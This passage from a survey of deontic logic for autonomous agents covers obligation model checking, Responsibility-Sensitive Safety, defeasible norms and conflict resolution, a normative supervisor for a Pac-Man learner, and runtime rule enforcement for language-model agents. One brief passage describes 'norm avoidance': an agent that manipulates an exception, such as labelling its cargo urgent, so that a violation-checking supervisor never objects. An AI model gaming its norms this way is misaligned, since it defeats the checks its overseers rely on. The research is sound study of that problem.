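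where $|T|$ counts the automaton's states and transitions, $\sigma$ is the largest number of transitions that leave any one state, $c_\lambda$ is the cost of finding the best and worst values, and $|\phi|$ is the length of the formula. The exponential term depends only on the formula. A formula of length 10 multiplies the size of the automaton by about a thousand, which is usually tolerable because people write short formulas.

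Conditional obligations cost more. To check what a car ought to do on the condition that $B$, the program may compare only those histories on which $B$ is true. It finds them by unrolling the automaton for $\tau$ steps, the number of steps needed to settle whether $B$ holds. The bound becomes

$$\sigma\big(|T| + \sigma^\tau |T|^2\, 2^{|B|} + \sigma^\tau c_\lambda\big) + \sigma |T|\, 2^{|\phi|}$$

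With four transitions per state, the new factor, $\sigma^\tau$, is 1,024 for a condition that takes five steps to settle and over a million for one that takes ten. It is therefore practical to check conditions about the next few moments but not about a whole journey.

The interval test also treats everything outside the agent as a single environment, whereas Horty's definition compares two actions separately for each thing other agents might do. Suppose $K$ is worth 1 if another car brakes and 5 if it doesn't, while $K'$ is worth 2 and 6. $K'$ is better in both cases, so it dominates $K$, but the intervals $[1, 5]$ and $[2, 6]$ overlap, so the test would keep both. Keeping an extra action can only remove obligations, because a formula is obligatory only if every remaining action guarantees it. The test could therefore miss some of a car's duties.

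### From the best first action to the best policy

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's 2022 checker works on MDPs and the expected ought. It uses value iteration, the repeated application of Bellman's equation, to find every optimal action in the starting state. For each of these actions, it builds a model in which that action is the only possible first move and passes the model to PRISM, a tool that checks PCTL formulas. The agent has the obligation if the formula holds in all of these models. Choices after the first move remain open, so the result is of little use for judging a whole route.

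Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's 2024 checker, which handles the strategic ought, removes this difficulty. It computes an optimal policy for the whole MDP and deletes every action that the policy doesn't choose. This leaves a Markov chain, and another tool, Storm, checks the formula on it.

They tested the program on the cartpole problem, in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a hinged pole upright. Their model was a table of 50,000 states, with 15 actions each and over 3 million transitions, built from recordings of a cart that moved at random. They wrote 20 formulas about the angle of the pole and the position of the cart, for example that the pole stays in the middle fifth of its range with a probability of at least 0.1. They checked each formula both as an obligation and as a statement of ability, meaning that at least one policy ensures it.

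The published table gives times for seven of the formulas. Obligations took about 21 to 25 seconds each and ability statements about 47 to 63 seconds, on a laptop processor from 2011. Obligations are probably faster to check because the Markov chain had fewer than 200,000 transitions, while checking an ability requires the program to consider every policy in the full model. The probability threshold made almost no difference. Checking whether the pole reaches an extreme angle took 21.0 seconds with a threshold of 0.2 and 20.7 seconds with a threshold of 0.00001, presumably because Storm computes the probability before comparing it with the threshold. Because the table omits the answers, the test shows that the method is fast enough for a model of this size but not what the cart ought to do.

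### What tie-breaking loses

A strategic obligation depends on every optimal policy, but the 2024 checker examines only one. If several policies are optimal, it uses a tie-breaking rule to pick one.

Suppose a drone has two equally good routes to the hospital, one over a park and one over a car park, so it has no duty to prefer either. If the tie-breaking rule selects the park, the checker will still report a duty to make a flight over the park likely. Listing the drone's actions in a different order could reverse the answer. The checker can therefore report obligations that don't exist, but it never misses a real one, because a real obligation holds under all optimal policies, including the selected one.

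Under the strategic ought, an agent has latitude only when there are ties, so breaking them also removes the difference between what is forbidden and what is merely not required. On a single Markov chain, every PCTL formula is either true or false in the starting state. Whenever the checker finds that the drone has no duty to ensure $\phi$, it would therefore also find a duty to ensure $\neg\phi$.

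Shea-Blymyer and Abbas broke ties for simplicity, and they suggest that a modified algorithm could return "true" only if all optimal policies satisfy the formula. It could delete only the suboptimal actions and then check whether every policy of the remaining MDP satisfies the formula. Designers who use the current version should at least check whether their model has ties, which are common in symmetrical grids.

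### Refraining from refraining

In 2021 Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also used the dominance logic to examine Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), Mobileye's rules for self-driving cars. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed RSS in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They argued that test driving could never show that a car is safe enough, because by their estimate it would take about 30 billion miles to establish a rate of one fatality per billion hours, and any change to the software would require starting the test again. They therefore wanted rules that a car could provably follow. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) describes the aim as rules that guarantee collision avoidance as a mathematical theorem.

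An RSS car works out its proper response to each nearby car separately. Each response limits how much the car may accelerate, and the car obeys the strictest limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call these "star-shape" calculations, and Shea-Blymyer and Abbas object that they do not account for accidents between other cars. For example, a driver who keeps braking for no reason may cause the car behind to brake. If a third car then runs into the second, most people would put some of the blame on the first driver.

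To express the objection in the logic, let $\phi$ stand for a crash between two other cars that the car $\alpha$ could help to bring about. The car deliberately causes the crash if $[\alpha\ \mathit{dstit}: \phi]$ is true. It refrains from causing the crash if it deliberately ensures that it doesn't cause it, $[\alpha\ \mathit{dstit}: \neg[\alpha\ \mathit{dstit}: \phi]]$. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inaction versus Refraining/Forebearing* describes this as a widely endorsed analysis of refraining, which is more than not doing something. A passenger asleep in the back seat doesn't cause the crash, but doesn't refrain from causing it either. Horty's logic contains the equivalence

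$$[\alpha\ \mathit{dstit}: \neg[\alpha\ \mathit{dstit}: \neg[\alpha\ \mathit{dstit}: \phi]]] \equiv [\alpha\ \mathit{dstit}: \phi]$$

Refraining from refraining is the same as doing. Suppose that some of the car's actions guarantee the crash and others don't. The car causes the crash if it takes an action that guarantees it, and refrains if it takes any other action. It can therefore refrain from refraining only by taking an action that guarantees the crash. If no action guarantees the crash, the car neither causes it nor refrains from refraining. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas interpret RSS as allowing a car to refrain from refraining, and they conclude that RSS allows cars to facilitate accidents between others.

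The conclusion depends on the equivalence, on what "facilitate" means and on what RSS allows. The equivalence is the safest of the three. It can fail for a different operator, which Belnap used in *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency* (1991) for present facts that an earlier choice guaranteed. For that operator, refraining from refraining implies doing only if there are no "busy choosers", agents who make infinitely many choices in a finite time. *Doing and refraining from refraining* (1994) also notes that the equivalence fails in some models with such agents. This problem doesn't arise for $\mathit{dstit}$, which is about a single choice at a single moment, and a car's computer makes only finitely many decisions per second.

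The meaning of "facilitate" is a bigger problem. $[\alpha\ \mathit{dstit}: \phi]$ is true only if the car's action guarantees the crash whatever the other drivers do. Repeated braking doesn't guarantee that a third car will hit the second, since the third driver could keep a longer distance. So in the example that motivates the objection, the formulas for causing the crash and for refraining from refraining are both false. The result covers only cases in which a car can force two others to collide. A formula such as "the probability of a crash is at least 0.3" would be closer to what people mean by facilitating a crash, but the 2021 logic has no probabilities.

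RSS also probably doesn't take the position that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas attribute to it. One remark they cite presents star-shape calculations as a way to limit the computation and keep the safety proof manageable. If a car also had to speed up whenever another car approached fast from behind, this duty could conflict with a duty to brake for the car in front, and the program would have to consider all the vehicles together. That is a reason to leave such a duty out of the calculation, but it doesn't permit a car to cause crashes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also state that a car should never be part of the cause of an accident. Their fifth rule requires a car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another, and Mobileye's *responsibility sensitive safety* page likewise allows a car to swerve into the next lane only if this wouldn't cause a different collision. Shea-Blymyer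 and Abbas left the fifth rule out of their formalization because they considered it too vague.

The pairwise calculation still doesn't account for a crash between two other cars. Under RSS, the third driver would presumably be to blame for following too closely, but the equivalence can't settle that disagreement about responsibility. The formalization was useful mainly because it led Shea-Blymyer and Abbas to ask what RSS requires of a car when other cars are at risk.

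### Checking a highway controller

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas ran their 2021 checker on Alain Girault's 2004 controller, which lets a car join a highway, cruise and exit. If all cars use it, none collide. They modelled the controller as an automaton for a single car, in which almost every state can lead to a collision, since a reckless driver without the controller could hit the car at nearly any time.

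The automaton passed its mission tests: it could enter the highway, it could reach the exit within four steps, and it had at least one future without a collision. But the checker found that the car had no obligation to avoid collisions forever, except in the state where it has given up on entering. The car had no obligation to avoid a collision even at the next step, because no action could guarantee avoiding one.

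The car also had no obligation to avoid collisions *on the condition that no collision ever happens*. This condition limits which histories the program compares when it looks for the best actions. For the obligation to hold, those actions must still guarantee safety on all of their histories, including those with a reckless driver, and they can't. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas conclude that avoiding collisions is a task for the cars as a group. The result reflects the strict meaning of "guarantee", but a designer who reads only "no obligation to avoid a collision" could easily think that the controller is careless.

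They then changed the automaton so that the second driver usually avoided the car, and the car could choose whether to yield when it merged. A collision happened only if the car didn't yield and the other driver was determined to be aggressive. They tried two sets of weights and checked the state in which the car is about to enter. "Assertive" means that the car need not always wait for others to give it the right of way, and "aggressive" means that it deliberately ensures it doesn't wait.

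| Checked at the entry | Original | Changed, only yielding is optimal | Changed, not yielding is also optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to avoid a collision at the next step | No | Yes | No |
| Permission to drive assertively | Yes, trivially | No | Yes |
| Permission to drive aggressively | No | No | Yes |

The two changed versions differ only in their weights, so the designer's choice of weights determines whether the car has a duty of care or permission to be aggressive. Neither set achieves the aim of RSS, a car that may be assertive but not aggressive. The weights can also have side effects. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas imagined that the car was an ambulance that sometimes has to leave the highway early. The original automaton had permission to do so, but the changed one could lose it when the weights favoured polite cruising. Designers could easily miss this if they looked only at the weights.

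### Obligations nobody thought to ask about

In all of these tests, somebody had to choose the formula. An agent may have thousands of other obligations, some of which may be surprising, but listing them all isn't practical. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas found in 2022 that even a low limit on formula length can leave more than 100,000 formulas, most of them trivial. One random example concerned the probability that the agent stays in one square until it reaches another, but the first square was a wall that the agent could never enter.

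The procedure for learning what a designer finds interesting uses Bayesian optimization, a method for finding the maximum of a function with few evaluations. The function is the designer's interest in a formula, scored from 0 to 100, and each evaluation takes some of the designer's attention. A statistical model predicts the scores of unseen formulas. A genetic algorithm then combines pieces of formulas into promising candidates, and the model checker rejects those that aren't obligations of the agent. The designer scores the best remaining candidate, and the statistical model updates its predictions.

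Four computer science graduate students tested the tool on a small grid in which an agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. Each student scored 10 random obligations and then 20 that the tool proposed one at a time. Finally, they scored 10 new obligations from the trained tool mixed with 10 random ones. In this last round, the tool's obligations had a mean score of 66 and the random ones 13. On average, 95% of the obligations in a student's top quarter came from the tool.

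The tool found an obligation to reach a square next to the start with a probability of at least 0.6, which reveals the direction in which the agent prefers to set off. It also found an obligation that, under the 2022 reading of PCTL, means only that *some* policy would reach the goal more than 60% of the time, although it looks like a duty to do so. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas note that the agent meets it whatever its first action is. An obligation can therefore score highly because it mentions the goal, even if it reveals little about the agent.

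Four people are far too few to show how well the tool would work for designers in general. If it had no effect, all four would still favour it by chance one time in 16. The students also had similar training, and the grid had no ethical content, as Shea-Blymyer and Abbas acknowledge in calling the study an initial pilot. Random formulas are also a weak comparison because most are trivial. A simple filter for trivial formulas, or a designer writing formulas by hand, might have closed much of the gap.

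The model was also better at recognizing dull formulas than at ranking interesting ones. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.77 with the students' scores over all formulas, but only 0.16 among the formulas it had produced. It tended to repeat one fact that a student liked in slightly different formulas. This is a problem for a tool that is supposed to surprise people, since a search that follows a designer's interests may never reach an obligation that the designer hasn't thought to care about.

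## Deriving obligations from written norms and finding conflicts among them

Many of the norms an agent has to follow are already written down, for example in traffic law, hospital rules or a company handbook. If these rules are translated into a formal language, a program can combine them with the facts of the current situation to derive the agent's obligations, without needing a value function. The main difficulty is reaching sensible conclusions even though written norms have exceptions and conflict with each other.

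### Rules with exceptions

Suppose a city forbids drones to fly over a playground, but a hospital requires a drone carrying urgently needed blood to take the short route across it. In classical logic, adding premises never invalidates a conclusion, so the ban would still apply even after we learn that the cargo is urgent, and the two norms would produce a contradiction. Defeasible deontic logic lets a program withdraw a conclusion when given new facts. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues chose it for supervising a learning agent because it is simple, computationally efficient and easy to adapt when the norms change.

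*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* sets out the ingredients. A theory contains facts and three kinds of rule. A strict rule ($\rightarrow$) has no exceptions. A defeasible rule ($\Rightarrow$) yields its conclusion unless something defeats it. A defeater ($\leadsto$) can block a conclusion but never establish one. Rules with the subscript $O$ conclude that something is obligatory, while rules with the subscript $C$ define what counts as what, for example that turning right counts as proceeding. Finally, a superiority relation, $>$, ranks rules that conflict. The drone's theory is

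$$r_1:\ \Rightarrow_O \neg\mathit{over} \qquad r_2:\ \mathit{urgent} \Rightarrow_O \mathit{over} \qquad r_2 > r_1$$

Nothing stands to the left of the arrow in $r_1$, so the ban applies in every situation.

To prove an obligation defeasibly, the program works like a lawyer who prepares a case:

1. It finds a strict or defeasible rule for the obligation and proves the rule's conditions.
2. It collects all the rules for the opposite conclusion, including defeaters.
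3. It dismisses those whose conditions fail. Against each of the others, it needs an applicable rule on its own side that is stronger.

If any opposing rule remains after the third step, the proof fails. The program writes $+\partial_O A$ if it has proved that $A$ is obligatory, and $-\partial_O A$ if it has shown that no such proof exists. It uses $\Delta$ instead of $\partial$ for conclusions that rest only on facts and strict rules, which no defeasible rule can overturn. The theorem prover SPINdle computes all the tags in time proportional to the size of the theory.

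| Situation | Duty to fly over | Duty not to fly over |
|---|---|---|
| Cargo not urgent | $-\partial_O$ | $+\partial_O$ |
| Cargo urgent, $r_2 > r_1$ | $+\partial_O$ | $-\partial_O$ |
| Cargo urgent, no priority | $-\partial_O$ | $-\partial_O$ |
| Cargo urgent, $r_2$ a defeater | $-\partial_O$ | $-\partial_O$ |

Without the priority, both rules apply and each blocks the other, so the program derives neither a contradiction nor a duty. If an action is permitted whenever there is no duty against it, the drone is then permitted to cross the playground. A designer who forgot to enter the priority gets no error message.

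In the last row, the hospital only exempts urgent flights from the ban, by writing $\mathit{urgent} \leadsto_O \mathit{over}$. This is a strong permission, one that somebody has stated explicitly. Its tags are the same as those for the missing priority, so a designer who reads only the tags can't distinguish a deliberate exemption from an oversight, and finding conflicts has to be a separate task.

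### Finding the conflicts

A program can find direct contradictions from the rules alone by checking, for each pair with opposite conclusions, whether their conditions can hold together. The conditions of $r_1$ and $r_2$ can hold together, but those of "fly over if the cargo is urgent" and "don't fly over if it isn't" can't. This check is quick because a set of 100 norms has only 4,950 pairs, but it misses conflicts among larger groups. For example, if a drone has three one-hour errands all due in two hours, it can finish any two on time but not all three.

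Other conflicts arise through the consequences of actions. Piazza and Sabatini (2025), in *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, take an example from Plato in which Euthyphro ought to prosecute his father for murder and ought not to dishonour him. These duties conflict only because prosecuting one's father dishonours him. The logic therefore checks the conclusions of norms for consistency together with the background facts. It can derive either duty separately, but not the two together. Neufeld and colleagues' supervisor likewise adds strict rules that taking one action excludes all the others, so a duty to move up implies a duty not to move left.

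A theorem prover finds such a conflict only if somebody has written down the relevant consequence. For example, it would need to be given the travel times to find the conflict between the hospital's deadline and the playground norm.

A third group of conflicts appears only in certain states. In *Coco*, Ajmeri, Jiang and colleagues describe Bob, who has to be at work during working hours and has to take Alice, a child in his care, to her paediatrician within three hours if she falls ill. Bob can meet both commitments until Alice falls ill on a working morning. Their system, Coco, distinguishes a general commitment from its instances. An instance takes effect when the commitment's condition becomes true for particular people at a particular time. Two instances conflict if both are in effect and their required outcomes can't both hold.

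Coco then looks for a rule that determines which instance dominates. In this case, the guardian's commitment dominates the employee's. Such a rule can have conditions, so care for a child might take precedence only if the illness is serious. An instance that is dominated can't dominate another. Suppose Bob's work normally takes precedence over a phone call he has promised his sister. Once he has left for the paediatrician, his work commitment no longer counts against the call, and he ought to call her from the waiting room.

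Ajmeri and colleagues resolve conflicts while the system runs so that they have to deal only with those that occur. A check at design time would have to consider every combination of conditions, and 20 yes-or-no conditions have more than a million. But finding a conflict at design time lets the designer ask the city and the hospital what they want, which a drone in flight has no time to do.

### Ranking, specificity and narrower norms

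Ranking the norms, as in $r_2 > r_1$, doesn't change their wording, but someone with the authority to do so must rank each pair that can conflict. Coco requires only a partial order, so norms that cannot conflict can stay unranked.

Specificity can supply many of the priorities automatically. Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)*, gives an exact definition. One norm overrides another if it meets three conditions:

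- The two norms require incompatible things, given the hard facts.
- Its condition implies the other's condition, but not the reverse.
- Its condition is compatible with what the other norm requires.

The third condition excludes norms about what to do after a breach. "If you kill, kill gently" has a narrower condition than "do not kill", but it isn't an exception that makes killing acceptable.

Parent applies the definition to Horty's example about table manners, which has three norms: you ought not to eat with your fingers, you ought to put your napkin on your lap, and if you are served asparagus, you ought to eat it with your fingers. The third norm overrides the first but doesn't affect the second, so a diner served asparagus should conclude that they ought to eat it with their fingers and still ought to put their napkin on their lap.

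Getting exactly this result is difficult because many deontic logics interpret "$A$ is obligatory if $B$" as "$A$ is true in all the best worlds where $B$ is true". Suppose nobody uses their fingers in the best worlds overall, and everybody does in the best worlds with asparagus. Then the best worlds overall contain no asparagus, and the logic forbids serving it. Parent calls this the fallacy of the prohibited exception. Some logics avoid it by dropping the general ban, but then a program has no rule to check a diner's behaviour against. Parent instead ranks worlds twice, by how good they are and by how normal they are. Eating asparagus with one's fingers is then exactly as good as eating another dish with a fork, and being served asparagus can be unusual without being bad.

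Preferring the more specific rule doesn't resolve a conflict when neither rule's condition implies the other's, as with "no flights over the playground in school hours" and "take the shortest route if the cargo is urgent". It can also give the wrong answer. A hospital's rule for urgent flights is more specific than a city's ban, but the city may well have higher authority.

A designer can also narrow the general norm until it no longer clashes. Piazza and Sabatini do this in default logic, where a rule has the form

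$$\frac{B : C_1, \dots, C_n}{D}$$

and means "if $B$ is proved, conclude $D$, provided that none of the $C_i$ has been proved false". They compare obligations in pairs and add the condition of the more specific one to the general one as a constraint. One of their examples concerns a dog called Fido. You ought not to kill Fido, but you ought to if Fido is attacking a child. After the change, the general norm applies only if the program can't prove that Fido is a dog attacking a child. If it can, a derivation of "you ought not to kill Fido" still has the form of a proof, but it fails the final check against the constraints.

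Piazza and Sabatini treat asparagus in the same way, with a single norm against using one's fingers "provided the meal is not asparagus". The norm doesn't apply when the meal is asparagus, but an obligation to use one's fingers would require a second norm. Narrowing a norm also makes it harder to maintain, because each exception adds a clause and the norm's author has to revisit it whenever another department adds an exception.

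The remaining option is to report the conflict to a person. This works better for a payment that can wait an hour than for a drone in flight, which needs at least a safe default, such as turning back, while the person decides.

### Does the specific norm win?

Lawyers have old maxims for choosing between conflicting norms: prefer the more specific, the more recent, or the one from the higher authority. Designers of multi-agent systems commonly implement all three. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) argues that the preference for the more specific norm is a red herring.

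Their calculus tracks what a speaker wants as the speaker's instructions change. Each instruction makes a behaviour obligatory, optional or impermissible in some context at some time, and the calculus infers from this the status of related behaviours. Obligations pass upwards to more general behaviours, so someone who must wear a helmet must wear head protection. This is the principle behind Ross's paradox. Prohibitions pass downwards to more specific behaviours, so someone who may not cook may not cook vegetables. If cooking is optional, no particular kind of cooking is obligatory, and nothing more general than cooking is impermissible. Later instructions can defeat any of these inferences.

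Suppose your sister says "you must cook on Monday" and "you cannot cook vegetables in the morning". Olson and colleagues point out that these norms don't conflict. An obligation to do something doesn't extend to every specific way of doing it, so the duty to cook doesn't include a duty to cook vegetables, and you can satisfy both instructions by cooking something else. The specific norm seems to override the general one only because cooking vegetables on Monday morning is impermissible whichever she said first.

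When two instructions really conflict, the later one takes precedence in the calculus. If your sister says "you cannot cook vegetables" and then "you must help cook vegetables", the second instruction creates an exception for helping, but other kinds of vegetable cooking, such as cooking peppers, remain forbidden. If she reverses the order, the prohibition cancels the duty to help, even though that duty is more specific. Olson and colleagues prove 12 theorems of this kind, covering cases where the two behaviours are identical, where one includes the other, and where they only partly overlap.

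Their argument is convincing for specific behaviours, but most written exceptions concern specific contexts. The asparagus norm and the ban on eating with fingers concern the same behaviour and differ only in their conditions. Under the first of the 12 theorems, the later norm prevails in such a case, whatever the contexts. A parent who explains the asparagus exception on Monday and repeats "don't eat with your fingers" on Tuesday would therefore cancel the exception, which few children or parents would expect.

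The calculus also depends on dates. Two conflicting clauses of one statute take effect together, so under the calculus's rules each would defeat the other and neither conclusion would follow. In a legal text, preferring the more specific norm can still resolve conflicts that recency can't. Olson and colleagues are modelling a conversation, where the most recent instruction is usually the best guide to what the speaker wants.

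### Norms as constraints on possible answers

In answer set programming, the programmer writes facts and rules, and a solver returns "answer sets", each a possible state of affairs that fits all of them. The language has two kinds of negation. `not p` is true if the solver can't prove `p`, while `-p` is true only if the solver can prove that `p` is false.

Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, encode an obligation as a constraint that eliminates every answer set in which the obligatory thing isn't true. To allow for an exception, they add a condition that switches the constraint off. In their simplified notation, the asparagus example becomes

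```
:- not -fingers, not asparagus.
:- asparagus, not fingers.
asparagus.
```

The first line rules out any answer set without `-fingers`, which means that the diner refrains from using their fingers, unless asparagus is on the plate. The second rules out any answer set with asparagus but without `fingers`. The third states as a fact that asparagus is on the plate. If the solver can make `fingers` either true or false, only answer sets with `fingers` remain. When Gupta and colleagues replace asparagus with an apple, only answer sets with `-fingers` remain.

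The encoding is short, and existing solvers can run it, but its output does not distinguish what ought to happen from what does, because nothing marks `fingers` as a duty. If the diner is served asparagus and in fact uses a fork, the program has no answer set unless the programmer foresaw this breach and wrote a condition that also switches off the second constraint. Gupta and colleagues write such conditions for a larger example about a borrowed car. The borrower ought to return the car, do so before noon and keep the battery at the same level, but the car may be wrecked, or the borrower may be sick or broke. These three duties and their excuses take almost 40 lines of code and comments.

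The systems in this section also behave very differently when two applicable norms demand opposite things and nothing ranks them:

| System | Result |
|---|---|
| Defeasible deontic logic | Neither duty |
| Piazza and Sabatini's default logic | Two alternative sets of duties, with one of the two in each |
| Gupta and colleagues' constraints | No answer set, so no answer about any other norm either |
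| Coco | Two or more alternative models |
| Olson and colleagues' calculus | The duty from the later norm |

Two alternatives are the most useful result for a designer who wants to learn about conflicts, because they show what the choice is. An empty result is less useful but hard to overlook. Defeasible deontic logic keeps a conflict from affecting unrelated obligations, so the napkin must stay on the lap whatever is concluded about eating with the fingers, but it also makes the conflict easiest to miss.

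### A supervisor for a learning agent

Neufeld and colleagues' normative supervisor applies defeasible deontic logic to a trained agent's choice of actions. It is a separate module between the agent and its environment. At each step, it translates the current state into facts, such as the positions of nearby objects, and adds the norms as rules. The reasoner SPINdle derives the conclusions, and the supervisor removes the actions that don't comply with the norms. The agent then takes the remaining action with the highest learned value. The supervisor needs labelled states but not a full model of the environment.

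Sometimes no action complies with all the rules. For example, the drone may be forbidden to fly over the playground ahead, a prison on the left or a helipad on the right, and also forbidden to turn back. None of these prohibitions contradicts another, but together they exclude every move. The supervisor then scores each action by how much of the rule set it violates and allows only those that violate the least.

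*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* also uses the supervisor during training. Whenever the program can prove that the chosen action is forbidden, the agent receives a penalty, so it learns to avoid penalties while pursuing its mission. The test used a small version of the arcade game Pac-Man, with a grid of 15 cells, one ghost and 11 food pellets. Winning earned 500 points and eating the ghost earned 200. Pac-Man can eat the ghost only for a while after eating a "power pellet". The only duty was to be benevolent. Under further norms, eating a person isn't benevolent, and eating a scared ghost counts as eating a person. The agents trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games.

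| Training | Supervisor during play | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission only | No | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Mission only | Yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Mission and norms | No | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Mission and norms | Yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

Supervision alone made the agent harmless but much worse at the game, because it had learned to play by eating ghosts and the supervisor stopped it at the last moment. The paper compares this to a car that finds out a road is private only when it gets there, and then has to turn back. An agent trained with the norms could plan around them from the start, but without supervision it still ate a ghost in about one game in seven. Combining training and supervision worked best, and the agent ate only one ghost in 1,000 games. Pac-Man collided with that ghost just as he ate the power pellet, so the ghost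 wasn't yet scared when the supervisor judged the move.

These results are good evidence for combining the two methods, but the grid was tiny, and a rule set with one duty can't test how the system handles conflicts. The paper acknowledges a weakness in its handling of conflicts. If one norm requires $b$ and a lower-ranked norm forbids it, the supervisor treats doing $b$ as fully compliant. That is reasonable if the conflict was outside the agent's control, but less so if the agent's own earlier actions forced it to break one of the norms. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) analyses which rule sets these techniques can accommodate and proposes improvements.

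A learning agent can also exploit exceptions. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, identifies "norm avoidance", in which an agent games its norms much as other agents game their rewards. If urgent cargo lifts the ban on crossing the playground, a drone that can influence the label "urgent" may learn to make its cargo urgent. It would then comply with every rule, so a supervisor that checks only for violations would not object.

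### Rule sets for agents built on language models

An agent built on a language model can install software, export data or make payments by calling other programs. Its operator can put the norms into the model's instructions, but the model may misinterpret them or follow them only in part. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a prototype, AgenticRei, that keeps the norms outside the model. It intercepts each action the agent attempts and reduces it to who is acting, what the action is and what it affects. A logic engine then permits or prohibits the action without involving the model.

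One of their examples has the same structure as the drone example. A general norm prohibits every agent from exporting regulated datasets. A second norm permits the export if the agent presents a credential from a compliance authority named in the rule set, and an explicit priority places this permission above the prohibition. An agent without a credential from that authority can't export them. In Cedar, a rule language already in commercial use, prohibitions always override permissions, so users would have to narrow the prohibition itself to allow these exports.

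AgenticRei can also attach duties to permissions. In a financial example, an agent may make a large payment only with approval from a treasury authority, and must then file a report with the US financial regulator within 15 days. Another norm waives the report for exempt customers. The engine also reasons about categories, so a ban on reading protected health information covers genetic test results once someone classifies them as health information.

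AgenticRei blocks every action that no norm explicitly permits, whereas the Pac-Man agent received a penalty only if the program could prove that an action was forbidden. A missing norm therefore lets Pac-Man do something harmful, but under AgenticRei it stops a company's agent from doing something useful, which the company will soon notice.

The prototype can reliably enforce prohibitions but not duties. It can block a forbidden action even if an attacker has manipulated the model. It can't make the model carry out a duty, such as filing a report, so it gives the agent the text of the duty, records a deadline and raises an alert if the deadline passes.

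On a single machine, Joshi and colleagues measured less than 10 milliseconds per decision, including less than one for the logical query, so the check adds little to the time an agent spends on an action. They describe these measurements as preliminary, and the prototype only simulates credential checks. They haven't measured how often a realistic rule set gives the answer its writers intended. AgenticRei also can't yet search a rule set for conflicts before an agent uses it, so a company would discover a missing priority while the agent was running.

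### From ordinary language to rules

All of these systems start from formulas that somebody has translated from sentences, and the translation can decide the outcome. For example, the sign "No drones over the playground except in emergencies" can be read in three ways, and its wording doesn't settle which is right. In an emergency, the ban might simply lapse, which the designer would write as a narrower norm. The drone might instead have an explicit permission that also overrides other bans, which the designer would write as a strong permission. Or, if the hospital wrote the sign, the drone might be expected to take the short route over the playground, which the designer would write as a defeasible rule with a priority. A drone that takes the detour violates a duty only under the third reading.

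Most words in a norm, like "emergency", need rules that define them. The Pac-Man rule set doesn't define benevolence. It gives one example of behaviour that isn't benevolent, so anything else the agent does counts as benevolent. Translating norms into a formal language also loses some distinctions. "It ought to be that if you go, you tell them" and "if you go, you ought to tell them" are different claims in deontic logic, but Gupta and colleagues translate both into the same constraint.

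Doing this work by hand limits the size of a rule set. Joshi and colleagues note that it takes experts in both governance and formal logic, whom few teams have. Alcaraz points out that users of such systems often have to write the norms by hand, and that finding all the reasons that suspend or reinstate a norm can be even harder. His thesis offers an algorithm that extracts these reasons automatically. Olson and colleagues leave ambiguous and insincere instructions to future work.

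Joshi and colleagues suggest having a language model draft the rules and then verifying the draft formally. Verification can show that the draft is consistent and contains no unranked conflict, but not that it means what the city council meant, because the council's intention isn't written in any language the verifier can process. A person still has to compare the draft with that intention, and the most practical way may be to check what the rules imply in particular cases, such as a drone carrying urgent blood on a school day.

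## What an agent ought to do after it has broken a duty

Some norms apply only after somebody has broken another norm. A drone that has crossed the playground and spilled part of its cargo can no longer obey the ban on crossing, but it may have a duty to report the spill. Philosophers call such a duty a contrary-to-duty obligation. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) finds one in Article 20 of the EU's AI Act. High-risk AI systems must meet the Act's requirements, and if one doesn't, a duty to take corrective action arises. The new duty can also fall on somebody other than the offender. If a "notified body", which assesses such systems, fails to fulfil certain duties, the authority responsible for it must act.

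Lawyers write such norms all the time, but they are surprisingly hard to express in logic.

### Chisholm's four sentences

Roderick Chisholm published the standard puzzle in 1963. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* uses, it amounts to this:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that, if he goes, he tells them beforehand.
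3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them that he is coming.
4. He doesn't go.

The sentences seem consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. A good translation into logic should preserve both features. With $g$ for "Jones goes" and $t$ for "Jones tells them", the most natural translation into standard deontic logic is $O g$, $O(g \rightarrow t)$, $\neg g \rightarrow O \neg t$ and $\neg g$. It produces a contradiction in three steps:

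- $O g$ and $O(g \rightarrow t)$ imply $O t$. Jones goes in every ideal world, and in every ideal world he tells them if he goes.
- $\neg g$ and $\neg g \rightarrow O \neg t$ imply $O \neg t$.
- The logic contains $O t \rightarrow \neg O \neg t$, so $O t$ and $O \neg t$ can't both hold.

In each of the two conditional sentences, $O$ can go before the whole conditional or before only its conclusion, which gives four translations.

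| "If he goes, he tells" | "If he doesn't go, he doesn't tell" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $O(g \rightarrow t)$ | $\neg g \rightarrow O \neg t$ | Contradiction |
| $O(g \rightarrow t)$ | $O(\neg g \rightarrow \neg t)$ | The norm for staying at home follows from $O g$ |
| $g \rightarrow O t$ | $\neg g \rightarrow O \neg t$ | The norm for going follows from $\neg g$ |
| $g \rightarrow O t$ | $O(\neg g \rightarrow \neg t)$ | Both conditional norms are redundant |

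The redundancies arise because an ordinary logical conditional is true whenever its condition is false. Jones goes in every ideal world, so any statement of the form "if he doesn't go, then ..." is true there. Likewise, once Jones has stayed at home, "if he goes, he ought to tell them" and "if he goes, he ought to rob them" are both true.

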